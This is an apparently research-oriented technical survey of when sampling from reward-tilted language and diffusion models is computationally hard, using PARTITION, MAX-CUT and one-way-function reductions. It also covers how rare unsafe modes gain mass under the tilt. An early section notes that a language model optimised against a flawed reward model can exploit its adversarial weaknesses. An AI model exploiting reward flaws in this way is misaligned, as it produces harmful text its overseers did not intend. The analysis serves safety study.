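# When sampling from a reward-tilted model is computationally hard, and what happens to rare unsafe modes

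## The tilted distribution, and what it means to sample from it

A generative model is a probability distribution from which a computer can draw examples. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and a diffusion model, the common kind of image generator, does the same for images. Developers first train such a model to imitate a large body of data, which produces the base model, p. Its outputs are as mixed as the data, so some are useful, many are mediocre and a few are harmful. Much of alignment practice aims to move probability towards the outputs people prefer while keeping the rest of what the model has learned.

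The preferences enter through a reward r, a function that gives each complete output x a number. Often r is itself a neural network, which developers train to predict which of two texts a person would choose. High reward and closeness to the base model pull against each other, and the standard way of trading them off has exactly one solution:

q(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The tilted distribution multiplies each output's base probability by exp(r/β), which grows exponentially with the output's reward r. When the temperature β is low, small differences in reward change this factor a lot. Dividing by the normalising constant Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the base model, makes the probabilities sum to one.

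Reinforcement learning from human feedback is meant to produce samples from q by adjusting the model's weights. Many other methods have the same goal but filter or reweight outputs during generation, leaving the weights unchanged. Ordinary sampling from p takes little compute, while sampling from q may also take little or may be infeasible on any computer. The approximate methods in use can give small clusters of outputs very different probabilities than q does.

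### Where the exponential comes from

The trade-off needs a measure of how far a new distribution s has moved from p. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(s, p) is the average of log(s(x)/p(x)) over draws from s, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is zero when s and p agree, and infinite when s produces something that p never produces. The objective is then

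J(s) = (average reward under s) − β · KL(s, p).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the second term is needed. Without it, the best s puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

The proof that q maximises J is short, and Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, give it in a few lines. By the definition of q, log q(x) = log p(x) + r(x)/β − log Z. Putting this into the KL divergence between s and q gives

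KL(s, q) = KL(s, p) − (average reward under s)/β + log Z,

and multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(s) = β log Z − β · KL(s, q).

The first term on the right does not depend on s. The second is never positive and is zero only when s = q, so q is the unique maximiser of J, provided Z is finite. Any other distribution s falls short of the maximum J by exactly β · KL(s, q).

Korbak and colleagues read the same formula as Bayes' rule, with p as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and q as the posterior. Conditioning is the special case where exp(r/β) is replaced by 1 for allowed outputs and 0 for forbidden ones, so q is the base model restricted to the allowed outputs. Many of the hardness proofs concern this case.

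Replacing KL divergence with another penalty changes the target distribution. Moitra and colleagues compare it with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move through the space of outputs to turn one distribution into the other. Under a Wasserstein penalty, the best policy shifts each base draw to a nearby output with a better score. The KL tilt instead changes only how often each output occurs, so every output q can produce, good or bad, was already possible under p.

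### A mode seen once in ten thousand draws

A mode is a cluster of similar outputs, separated from other clusters by outputs of low probability. In this example, the base model has three modes, every output within a mode has the same reward, and β = 1.

| Mode | Base mass | Reward | exp(reward) | Base mass × exp(reward) | Tilted mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.0999 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.738 | 0.19 |
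| C | 0.0001 | 10 | 22,026 | 2.203 | 0.57 |

The products add up to Z = 3.84, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. Mode C appears about once in 10,000 draws from the base model, but it has more than half the mass under the tilted distribution.

Mode C's tilted mass is very sensitive to the temperature β, rising from about 0.0125 at β = 2 to more than 0.999 at β = 0.5. A developer who tunes β by looking at typical outputs of p gets little warning of this, because C hardly ever appears in them.

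Suppose C is an unsafe mode whose texts are harmful, and the reward model mistakenly scores them at 10. If it had scored them at 0, C's tilted mass would have been about 0.00006. The error multiplies that mass by more than 9,000. Even a perfect sampler would then produce harmful text more than half the time, because the error is in the target distribution. Korbak and colleagues point out that reward models are known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that a language model optimised against one can exploit this weakness.

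A sampler can also fail to approximate q, which Korbak and colleagues distinguish from misspecifying the target. This matters for safety because the two faults can offset each other. Best-of-10, which draws ten base texts and keeps the top-scoring one, would return C only about once in a thousand runs, making it a very poor sampler of q but far safer than an exact one.

A poor sampler can also be less safe than an exact one. Suppose the reward model correctly scores C at −10. Then q gives C a mass of about three in a billion, and a sampler that returned base draws would produce C about 36,000 times as often. Whether better sampling makes a model safer therefore depends on how the reward scores the unsafe modes. More computation brings the output closer to q, but improving q itself requires a better reward.

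### How close is close enough

Practical samplers are approximate, so theorems about them allow some error. The most common measure of this error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. If a sampler is within 0.01 of q, the probability that its output has any given property is within one percentage point of the probability under q.

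That guarantee is weak for rare modes. A sampler can omit a mode with tilted mass 0.01, spread the missing mass over everything else, and still lie within 0.01 of q. It can also raise an unsafe mode from its tilted mass of one in a million to about one in a hundred, a ten-thousandfold increase, and stay within the same distance.

Looking only at outputs inside the mode does not help. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that conditioning two distributions on an event increases the total variation distance between them by at most a factor of one over the event's probability. If the distance is 0.01 and the event has probability 0.01, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

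Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately designed one of the guarantees in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* so that errors in the tail enter only as a small probability of failure. This is sensible for solving mathematics problems, where a sampler that goes wrong once in a hundred runs is still a good one. But keeping a one-in-a-million harm at one in a million depends entirely on how accurately the sampler handles the tail.

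KL divergence penalizes the two errors unequally. Dropping the mode of tilted mass 0.01 gives a KL(s, q) of about 0.010 nats, while inflating the one-in-a-million mode to one in a hundred gives about 0.082. Even a large omission can add little KL. In the three-mode example, a sampler that produces A and B in the right proportions but never produces C misses 57% of the target's mass. Its KL(s, q) is only 0.85 nats, and its J of 0.49 is still higher than the base model's 0.20.

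With the arguments swapped, KL(q, s) is infinite for that sampler, because q produces texts that s never does. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) therefore estimate the divergence in both directions to detect methods that drop modes.

Work on diffusion models often uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, which averages the square of the distance moved and then takes the root. This distance stays small when every pixel of an image is very slightly off, while total variation may count the same image as a complete miss. It can also stay small when a mode is missing. Omitting a mode of mass m whose nearest neighbour lies at distance D gives an error of about D√m, so omitting a mode of mass 0.01 at distance 2 gives an error of 0.2. That would fit within the tolerance of 1/4 for which Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026),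 in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, prove their main hardness result.

### Writing q one token at a time

Language models generate text from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The base model gives the probability of each next token given the text so far, and sampling from p means drawing tokens in turn from these probabilities. It would be convenient to sample from q in the same way, but this would require q's next-token probabilities.

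Let V(x₁…xₜ) be the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the base model's completions of the partial text x₁…xₜ. This is the value function. Adding up q over all texts that open with x₁…xₜ gives p(x₁…xₜ) · V(x₁…xₜ) / Z. Dividing by the same expression for the text one token shorter gives

q(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) = p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · V(x₁…xₜ) / V(x₁…xₜ₋₁).

The correct next-token probability is therefore the base model's, adjusted by how much the new token raises or lowers the value V. If V is known, sampling from q is nearly as easy as sampling from p. For the empty text, V equals Z.

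The average is hard to compute because it covers every possible completion. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ of them. This can be a problem even when the reward is simple. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text ends in the word "love", which requires a sum over exponentially many sequences.

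One could estimate V by sampling completions, but rare modes again make the estimate unreliable. Suppose that in the three-mode example the base model opens half its texts with token u and half with token v. All C texts open with u, all B texts open with v, and the remaining texts in each half belong to A. Then V(u) is about 5.4 and V(v) about 2.3, so q should open with u 70% of the time. But only one u completion in 5,000 belongs to C, so a sample of 100 u completions will contain no C 98% of the time. Someone who draws such a sample will estimate V(u) as 1 and choose u only about 30% of the time.

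In practice, developers more often train a network, called a process reward model, to predict the value of partial texts. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2026) quantifies how errors in these predictions affect sampling. For texts of n tokens, an exact value function allows sampling with a number of queries proportional to n. If the values are right only to within a constant factor, known algorithms need roughly n² queries, and the paper proves that in general no algorithm can do substantially better.

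Some cases avoid the exponential sum. Fixing the opening of a text is trivial, since the model continues from there. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, add that if the model's memory of the past fits into a bounded number of states, dynamic programming can handle any constraint that a finite-state machine can check. Modern language models have no such bound, so *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) uses a simpler model with hidden states to approximate the possible continuations, which makes the sum feasible but inexact.

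### What "hard" can mean

A problem that involves a sum of exponentially many terms isn't necessarily hard, because there may be a shortcut. Proofs of hardness differ in their assumptions and in the access they give the algorithm to the base model. The algorithm may receive only finished samples and their rewards, or it may be able to ask for next-token probabilities. For diffusion models, it usually receives scores at any noise level, which are the gradients of the log density of p after blurring with Gaussian noise. Under mild conditions, scores are enough to sample from p efficiently.

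NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time polynomial in the size of the problem. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem in NP. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li et al., 2025) gives a simple example. The base model tosses D fair coins. Each coin has a whole-number weight, and an output is allowed if the weights of the heads add up to a given total. Checking an output only requires adding up the weights of the heads, but producing an allowed output solves the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. The base model is simple and fully known, so all the difficulty comes from the constraint.

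Samplers use randomness, so the theorems usually include the condition "unless NP ⊆ BPP". BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. If BPP contained NP, fast randomised algorithms would exist for thousands of problems that have resisted them, and few complexity theorists expect that.

**#P-hardness.** #P (say "sharp P") contains the counting versions of such problems, where the task is to find how many solutions there are. Pachet and Roy build a language model that writes m random bits and reads them as true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula. The model stops there if the values satisfy the formula, and otherwise writes one more symbol before stopping. Every next-token probability is quick to compute, but the probability that the text stops at the earlier point is the number of satisfying assignments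 divided by 2ᵐ, so computing this normalising constant exactly is #P-hard.

That statement depends partly on exactness. Computing the permanent of a non-negative matrix exactly is also #P-hard, yet efficient randomised algorithms can estimate it to any desired accuracy. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani showed in 1986 that approximate counting and approximate sampling are equally difficult for a large family of problems, so #P-hardness alone does not rule out a good approximate sampler. In Pachet and Roy's construction, however, approximate sampling is also hard, because even a rough sampler for the texts that stop early would return satisfying assignments, and finding one is NP-hard.

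Training the constraint into the model's weights does not always avoid this problem. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if P ≠ NP, there are a fast language model and a fast-to-check constraint for which no fast language model produces exactly the allowed texts.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the hard instances may be unusual. Cryptography offers a stronger notion of hardness through one-way functions, which are quick to compute but take more than polynomial time to invert on average. In *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) start from a distribution over pairs of a random string and its image under such a function. Drawing a pair is easy, but drawing the string given only its image requires inverting the function. If one-way functions exist, every fast algorithm in their setting must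 be badly inaccurate for more than a tenth of observations, even though the scores of the base distribution are easy to compute.

**Query lower bounds** count how often an algorithm must consult the model or the reward, and they need no unproven conjecture. Botta and colleagues hide a secret string of D − 1 bits in a language model so that only texts opening with the string can satisfy the constraint, and a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. Finding an allowed text therefore takes on the order of 2^(D−1) queries.

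For tilts, the relevant quantity is the coverage, the largest value of q(x)/p(x), which is about 5,700 in the three-mode example. Rohatgi and colleagues show that an algorithm with access only to samples and rewards needs, in the worst case, a number of reward evaluations proportional to the coverage. This holds even if the algorithm's output distribution is allowed to be as far as 1/4 from q in total variation, so the lower bound applies to rough approximations as well as precise ones.

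Query bounds are limited because they assume black-box access to the model. Someone who could read the weights of Botta and colleagues' model might find the secret string immediately, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. The knapsack example remains hard even for someone who can read the weights, but this depends on a conjecture.

Finally, a sampling problem can be easy even if a particular method is slow. Many samplers repeatedly revise an output using a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The mixing time is the number of steps the chain needs to get close to its target distribution from any starting state. A chain that changes one word at a time may take an enormous number of steps to get from mode A to mode C, because nearly all the texts in between are improbable. But someone who has the table of three modes and can draw from each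 can sample from q by using one random number to choose a mode, then drawing from it.

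## A quadratic reward that encodes an NP-hard problem

Even a simple reward can make sampling hard. In February 2026, Moitra and colleagues proved that, for diffusion models, some quadratic rewards leave the tilted distribution easy to sample from, while others make sampling NP-hard. One of the hard rewards depends on the output only through a single weighted sum.

A quadratic reward has the form r(x) = xᵀAx + b·x, where x is a vector of d numbers, A is a symmetric d × d matrix and b is a vector. Such rewards are useful for tasks like restoring an image x from incomplete measurements y = Mx + noise, where the noise has standard deviation s. The reward −|Mx − y|²/(2s²) is, up to a constant, the log probability of the measurements given the image, so the tilted distribution is a distribution over images consistent with the measurements. In this section β = 1, because dividing A and b by β has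 the same effect as setting the temperature.

### What a score oracle provides

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes a data vector X with Gaussian noise Z to get √(1 − σ²)·X + σ·Z, where the noise level σ runs from 0 (clean data) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to estimate X from this noisy vector. To generate an output, the sampler starts from pure noise and lowers σ in small steps, using the network's estimate to update the vector each time.

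The score at level σ is the gradient of these noisy vectors' log density, and it points in the direction where the density rises fastest. Bruna and Han (2024) explain in *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport* that a short formula converts the score into the best estimate of X and back. A score oracle is an idealised diffusion model that returns the exact score for any vector and any σ between 0 and 1. Sitan Chen and colleagues proved in 2023 that if outputs have bounded length, a sampler with this oracle can come within any Wasserstein-2 distance ε of the base model in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and the length bound.

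### The reduction from PARTITION

PARTITION is the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers w = (w₁, …, w_d) can be split into two groups with equal sums. This is equivalent to deciding whether there is a sign vector x, with every entry +1 or −1, for which w·x = 0.

Moitra and colleagues turn each list into a sampling problem. Their base model is uniform over all 2ᵈ sign vectors. Its coordinates are independent, and each noisy coordinate is a mixture of two Gaussians, so anyone can compute the scores quickly. Access to the oracle therefore adds no computing power. The reward is

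r(x) = −(d + 5)(w·x)².

This corresponds to A = −(d + 5)wwᵀ, a matrix of rank one.

A sign vector that solves the problem has reward 0 and weight exp(0) = 1. For any other sign vector, w·x is a non-zero integer, so the reward is at most −(d + 5). There are at most 2ᵈ of these vectors, so their combined weight is at most 2ᵈ·e^(−(d+5)) = e⁻⁵(2/e)ᵈ, which is less than 1/100. If a solution x exists, −x is also a solution, so the solutions have a combined weight of at least 2 and hold at least 2/(2 + 1/100) = 200/201 of the tilted mass, or about 99.5%.

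Suppose that a fast sampler always comes within Wasserstein-2 distance 1/4 of the tilted distribution. Replacing each coordinate of its output by its sign gives a sign vector. We can pair the sampler's outputs with exact tilted draws so that the average squared distance is at most 1/16. If an output rounds to a different sign vector from its paired draw, the unrounded output and the draw are at least 1 apart, which can happen at most 1/16 of the time. The rounded output therefore solves the problem with probability at least 200/201 − 1/16, which is more than 0.9.

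The last step is to check whether w·x = 0. This check always fails if the list has no solution and succeeds more than 90% of the time if it has one. The sampler would thus put PARTITION in BPP, and since every problem in NP reduces to PARTITION, all of NP would be in BPP too.

The argument also applies to much worse samplers. Because the check never accepts a wrong answer, one can repeat the procedure, and a sampler that found a solution once in a thousand runs would be good enough. So unless NP ⊆ BPP, every fast sampler returns solutions in fewer than one run in a thousand on some lists, even though solutions hold over 99% of the tilted mass.

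For w = (1, 2, 3), d = 3 and the reward is −8(w·x)². The eight sign vectors form four pairs:

| Sign vectors | w·x | Reward | Base mass of the pair | Tilted mass of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +, −) and (−, −, +) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 − 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| (+, −, +) and (−, +, −) | ±2 | −32 | 0.25 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| (−, +, +) and (+, −, −) | ±4 | −128 | 0.25 | 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶ |
| (+, +, +) and (−, −, −) | ±6 | −288 | 0.25 | 8 × 10⁻¹²⁶ |

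With only eight vectors, a few base draws are enough to find a solution. But the same pattern extends to any size, with the powers of two 1, 2, 4, … followed by their sum as the last entry. Such a list balances only when all the powers of two are on one side and their sum is on the other, so there are always exactly two solutions. At d = 50, each solution has a base mass of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, yet the two together have all but a billionth of the tilted mass.

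Each is a mode so rare under the base model that no feasible number of base draws would include it. A person can spot the answer in this list immediately, but nobody knows a fast method for lists in general.

### The link to Ising models

Tilting the uniform distribution over sign vectors by a quadratic reward produces an Ising model, in which each sign vector has probability proportional to the exponential of a quadratic function. Physicists have studied these distributions for about a century, originally as models of magnetism.

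Bruna and Han used the connection to apply known hardness results to diffusion models. For a reward −½xᵀQx, these results depend on the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Q, which measures how much the reward's curvature varies with direction. Once the gap exceeds 2, no efficient sampler works for every Q unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised algorithms. When the gap is below 1, a simple Markov chain that updates one sign at a time works. The evidence of hardness is weaker for gaps between 1 and 2.

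They also showed that sampling can be hard when outputs are continuous. If each sign vector becomes the centre of a narrow Gaussian, a sampler for the resulting smooth distribution with total variation error ε gives a sampler for the Ising model with error 1.1ε.

In *Sampling Approximately Low-Rank Ising Models* (2022), Koehler, Lee and Risteski had already used PARTITION to prove that an Ising model with a single large negative eigenvalue can be hard to sample from. The February paper combines this argument with Bruna and Han's. Gupta and colleagues' cryptographic proof also covers negative quadratics, but not specifically those of rank one.

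### Linear rewards and the shifted score

If the reward is linear, r(x) = v·x, sampling from the tilted distribution is about as easy as sampling from the base model. Moitra and colleagues show that the scores of the tilted distribution come directly from those of the base model. With s(x, σ) for the base score,

tilted score at (x, σ) = v/√(1 − σ²) + s(x + σ²v/√(1 − σ²), σ).

The density of the noisy tilted vectors contains the exponential of a linear function, from the reward, multiplied by the exponential of a negative quadratic, from the Gaussian noise. Completing the square turns this product into the same Gaussian with a shifted centre, times a factor that is easy to compute. A program can therefore run the ordinary diffusion sampler, query the oracle at shifted points and add a constant vector to each answer.

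This can make a rare mode reachable with little computation. Suppose the base model has two narrow modes, one at position 0 with mass 0.9999 and one at position 10 with mass 0.0001, and the reward equals the position. Tilting multiplies the second mode's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its mass to 69%. Drawing base samples and checking their rewards would take about 10,000 draws to find this mode once. With exact scores, a single run of the diffusion sampler reaches it 69% of the time. The coverage lower bound doesn't apply here because it assumes access only to samples and rewards.

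### Positive quadratics and other convex rewards

Some quadratic rewards reduce to linear ones. The Hubbard–Stratonovich transform, a standard tool in statistical physics, rests on the identity

exp(u²/2) = the average of exp(z·u) over a standard normal z.

If the reward is ½(ℓ·x)² for some vector ℓ, setting u = ℓ·x shows that the tilted distribution is a mixture of linear tilts. To sample from it, one first draws a number z from the right distribution, then samples from the base model tilted by the linear reward z(ℓ·x).

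The right probability for z is proportional to exp(−z²/2) times Z(z), the average of exp(z(ℓ·x)) over the base model. Estimating Z(z) from base draws could take exponentially long, since rare outputs may dominate the average. Moitra and colleagues instead move from 0 to z in small steps. At each step they draw from the current linear tilt and estimate the ratio of the next average to the current one. No ratio is very large or very small, so a moderate number of draws is enough. Multiplying the estimated ratios gives an estimate of Z(z).

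A positive quadratic of rank k has the form ½|Lx|², where L has k rows, so z has k components. The algorithm evaluates Z on a grid of z values whose size grows exponentially with k. Its running time is polynomial in d, the length bound and the size of L, multiplied by powers of the form Dᵏ, kᵏ and (1/ε)ᵏ, where D is the largest value of |Lx|. The running time is polynomial for any fixed k, but the algorithm is practical only for very small k.

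Sampling is also hard for positive quadratic rewards when their rank is unlimited. The proof uses MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. If each vertex x_u is 0 or 1 depending on its group, the number of edges between the groups is the sum of (x_u − x_v)² over all edges, which is a positive quadratic. Using a large enough multiple of this sum as the reward concentrates the tilted distribution on the best divisions.

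In May 2026 Moitra and colleagues extended the positive result to any convex reward that depends on only a few dimensions. The reward is r(x) = f(Ax), where A now maps the output to k numbers and f is convex and changes at a rate of at most L (now a number). If R bounds the length of Ax, the running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε, the other size parameters and

M = (1 + 4LR)ᵏ.

With L = 1 and R = 10, M is 41 for one dimension, about 69,000 for three and about 10¹⁶ for ten.

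The algorithm places at most M points in the k-dimensional space and takes the tangent plane to f at each. It then adds up the exponentials of these linear functions and multiplies the sum by e. The scaled sum is at least exp(f) everywhere, and exceeds it by a factor of at most e times the number of points. Tilting by the scaled sum gives a finite mixture of linear tilts, which the algorithm can sample. It then corrects for the difference by rejection sampling, keeping each draw with probability exp(f) divided by the scaled sum.

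### Why concave rewards are harder

The method works because a convex function is the maximum of its tangent planes, and a sum of exponentials is close to the exponential of the maximum. No mixture of linear tilts can reproduce a curved concave reward, because the logarithm of any positive sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex. The Gaussian identity still holds for exp(−u²/2), but z·u becomes imaginary and the terms have alternating signs, so they can't be used as probabilities.

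In PARTITION, the sign vector x that maximises w·x is easy to find, because each sign only has to match the sign of its weight. A linear reward favours this extreme, and a convex function of w·x favours one or both extremes. The concave reward −(d + 5)(w·x)² instead favours values near zero, where there may be a huge number of near misses and only two exact solutions.

Koehler and colleagues found the same asymmetry in Ising models. Their sampler's running time depends mainly on the number of large positive eigenvalues, but it grows exponentially with the size of the negative ones. They note that this is counterintuitive, because in continuous problems a strongly concave log density makes sampling easier. Sampling is hard here because the concave reward is applied to a base model with exponentially many separate modes.

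Some concave rewards are easy to sample with for every base model. If a measurement y is the whole output x plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the reward is −|x − y|²/(2s²), which has the same curvature in every direction. Bruna and Han point out that y is then a noisy output, so one can rescale it, start the diffusion model from it at the matching noise level, and run the model down to zero noise. Rank alone therefore doesn't determine the difficulty, since this full-rank quadratic is easy even though a rank-one quadratic can be NP-hard.

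### Moving mass instead of reweighting it

The May paper also considers replacing the KL penalty with λ times the squared Wasserstein-2 distance from the base model. Moitra and colleagues prove that an optimal sampler then draws y from the base model and returns the x that maximises

r(x) − λ|x − y|².

If r is concave and the allowed outputs form a convex set, standard optimisation methods find this x quickly, even for the reward from the PARTITION proof. But the target has changed, and reaching it doesn't solve PARTITION. With w = (1, 2, 3), λ = 1 and all vectors of length up to √3 allowed, the base draw (1, −1, 1) moves to about (0.86, −1.28, 0.58). Its weighted sum falls from 2 to 0.02, so its reward is close to the maximum. But the new vector is not a sign vector, and rounding its entries to ±1 gives back (1, −1, 1), which is not a solution.

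A one-dimensional example in the May paper shows how the KL and Wasserstein penalties differ. The base model has two equal modes centred at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². The KL tilt with β = 1 leaves both modes roughly in place but cuts the left mode's mass from 50% to about 11%. The Wasserstein method with λ = 0.15 moves each draw y to 1 + y/2. The left mode keeps its 50% of the mass, but its centre moves to 0, where the base density is only about 3% of its peak.

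Suppose a reward model wrongly assigns a reward of 10 to a rare harmful mode, and all other outputs have reward 0. The KL tilt multiplies the mode's weight by e¹⁰ wherever it lies. The Wasserstein method moves every base draw within distance √(10/λ) into the mode, however rare it was, and leaves more distant draws unchanged. If the reward model instead correctly assigns the mode −10, the KL tilt nearly removes it. The Wasserstein method moves draws out of the mode only if a better output is close enough, so an isolated harmful mode can keep its entire base mass.

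Moitra and colleagues use MAX-CUT again to show that optimizing a convex quadratic reward can also be NP-hard under the Wasserstein penalty. When the reward depends on few dimensions, a grid search gets close to the best objective value, whether or not the reward is convex. Its running time is exponential in the number of those dimensions.

### How far the results reach

The rank-one hardness proof relies on very large numbers. PARTITION is easy when the weights are small, because a program can list the few sums reachable after each weight. In hard lists, the weights grow exponentially with d, and so do the entries of A. Moitra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of A, although they think one is unlikely to exist. Their own algorithm for positive quadratics has that kind of running time, so the results for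 positive and negative rewards are not quite comparable.

The huge values arise only because the reward has to be quadratic and of rank one. If the reward can be any quickly computable function, it can equal 0 on solutions and −(d + 5) on everything else, and the same proof works with modest values. The Ising results for matrices of higher rank don't need huge entries either.

All these results also assume exact scores. This strengthens the hardness theorem, since sampling is hard even with a perfect diffusion model, but it is a serious gap for the algorithms. A trained network is accurate on average over noisy versions of base outputs, and the linear-tilt method queries it elsewhere. In the example with modes at 0 and 10, the shift at σ = 0.99 is about 7, while nearly all noisy base vectors lie within 3 of zero, so there is almost no training data near the points the sampler queries.

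An approximate score function can have a small average error and still be very inaccurate in some regions. *The Tractability Landscape of Sampling with Inexact Scores* (Gu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) constructs two well-separated Gaussians and one approximate score function that has a tiny average error for both, so no algorithm can tell from it which Gaussian to sample. This example concerns scores without added noise. With scores at all noise levels, a small average error is enough for sampling from the base model, but how errors affect tilted sampling remains largely open.

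McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, try to close the gap by changing the training. They represent data as sign vectors and randomly rescale the coordinates before adding noise, so that the network also learns scores near the shifted points. They also append a two-valued reward to each vector as an extra coordinate, which makes any such reward linear. They test the method on small problems, including a 12-variable Ising model, Sudoku puzzles and images of handwritten digits.

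The problem is still NP-hard with the extra coordinate. The network has to learn the scores of outputs and rewards together, and in the 50-number example no realistic training set would contain a solution.

Finally, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, any particular base model and reward may still be easy.

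## Base models that are easy to sample and hard to condition

The PARTITION proof does not show how common the hard cases are. A stronger result from cryptography shows that, for some base models, conditioning is hard on typical inputs, even when the condition only fixes the second half of the output.

Conditioning is the tilt whose reward is 0 on allowed outputs and minus infinity on the rest. Its normalising constant Z is the base model's probability of producing an allowed output. Each allowed output becomes 1/Z times as likely as before, so the coverage is 1/Z.

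### A random string and its image

Multiplying two large primes is the best-known candidate for a one-way function. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds by hand, but finding the factors of 8,051 takes longer. A computer can multiply two thousand-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover the primes from their product.

The proof by Gupta and colleagues starts from a base model that writes pairs (s, f(s)), where s is a random n-bit string and f is a one-way function. A single sample conditioned on the second half being z inverts f at z, because its first half is a string that f maps to z. If each z comes from exactly one string, the base model writes z as the second half with probability Z = 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 100, sampling from the base model until z came up would take about 10³⁰ draws.

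This argument is enough for an algorithm that is given only the procedure for generating the pairs. A diffusion model also provides scores, so the proof must also show that the scores don't make conditioning easier.

### Encoding f(s) so that noise hides it

The plain pair (s, f(s)) may not work for diffusion models, because its scores may be infeasible to compute. A score amounts to a best guess at the clean output given a noisy one. With little noise, only one pair is close to the noisy vector, and rounding finds it. With moderate noise, many pairs are plausible, and the best guess has to average over them, combining weak evidence about both s and f(s). No fast way to do this is known. If none exists, no trained network could compute the scores, and the difficulty would lie in the diffusion model itself rather than in conditioning it.

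Montanari and Vu (2025), in *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions*, construct a distribution that is easy to sample by other means but hard to sample by diffusion. If a popular conjecture about statistical estimation holds, no fast algorithm can compute the diffusion sampler's steps for this distribution. Some fast approximations come extremely close to the best training loss that any fast algorithm can reach, yet produce samples far from the target.

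Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem by changing how the output represents f(s). Each bit of s gets a coordinate drawn from a Gaussian centred at R or −R, depending on the bit. Each bit of f(s) gets a coordinate drawn from a standard Gaussian restricted to a grid of spacing ε. The grid consists of the multiples of ε if the bit is +1, and is shifted by half a step if the bit is −1.

With ε = 0.1, for example, a +1 bit gives values such as 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and a −1 bit gives values such as 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. If we add noise with standard deviation 0.01, we can still read the bit correctly about 99% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the densities for the two bits differ by only about one part in a hundred million.

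The scores are now easy at every noise level:

- When the noise is well above ε, the grid coordinates carry almost no information about s. All coordinates are practically independent, and a network can compute the score one coordinate at a time.
- When the noise is well below R, the signs of the first coordinates reveal s. The network computes f(s), which is the easy direction, and then knows which grid each remaining coordinate uses.

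R is much larger than ε, so these two ranges overlap. A network of polynomial size can approximate all the scores, and the ordinary diffusion sampler draws from the base model in polynomial time.

The condition is a noisy measurement of the grid coordinates, with noise much smaller than ε. This corresponds to the quadratic reward from image restoration, a soft form of conditioning. To invert f at z, one places the bits of z on the grids, adds the noise, runs the conditional sampler on the result and reads s from the signs of the output.

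Even a rough sampler would invert f at least a quarter of the time, provided that for 90% of measurements its outputs can be paired with exact draws so that more than 90% of the pairs lie within distance 1/10. The measurements come from the base model's own outputs, so the failures occur on typical inputs, not only on specially chosen ones.

### The two lower bounds

Let d be the number of coordinates and m the number of measurements. Gupta and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, then for every m between d^0.01 and d/2 there is a base model with easy scores for which conditional sampling takes more than polynomial time. If some one-way function on m bits takes exponential time to invert, conditional sampling takes time 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0.

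Rejection sampling nearly matches the second bound. It draws outputs from the base model and accepts each with a probability that depends on how well that output fits the measurements. With m measurements and noise level η, a typical draw fits closely enough with probability roughly η^m, ignoring constants. Ten measurements with η = 0.1 would take around 10¹⁰ draws. In the hard construction, η is about 1/log² d, so the running time is exponential in m log log d instead of m. Even when d, the number of coordinates, is a million, log log d is only about 2.6, which leaves little room for a better general method.

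The theorem also limits particle methods, which extend many partial outputs in parallel and become exact as the number of particles grows. If polynomially many particles were always enough, these methods would invert one-way functions in polynomial time. Under the stronger assumption, they sometimes need exponentially many particles.

That stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, now needs more care because OpenAI released a preprint in October 2026 with a proposed refutation. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. The claimed running time is 2^(n/g(n)), where g grows without bound. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) explains that g grows extremely slowly.

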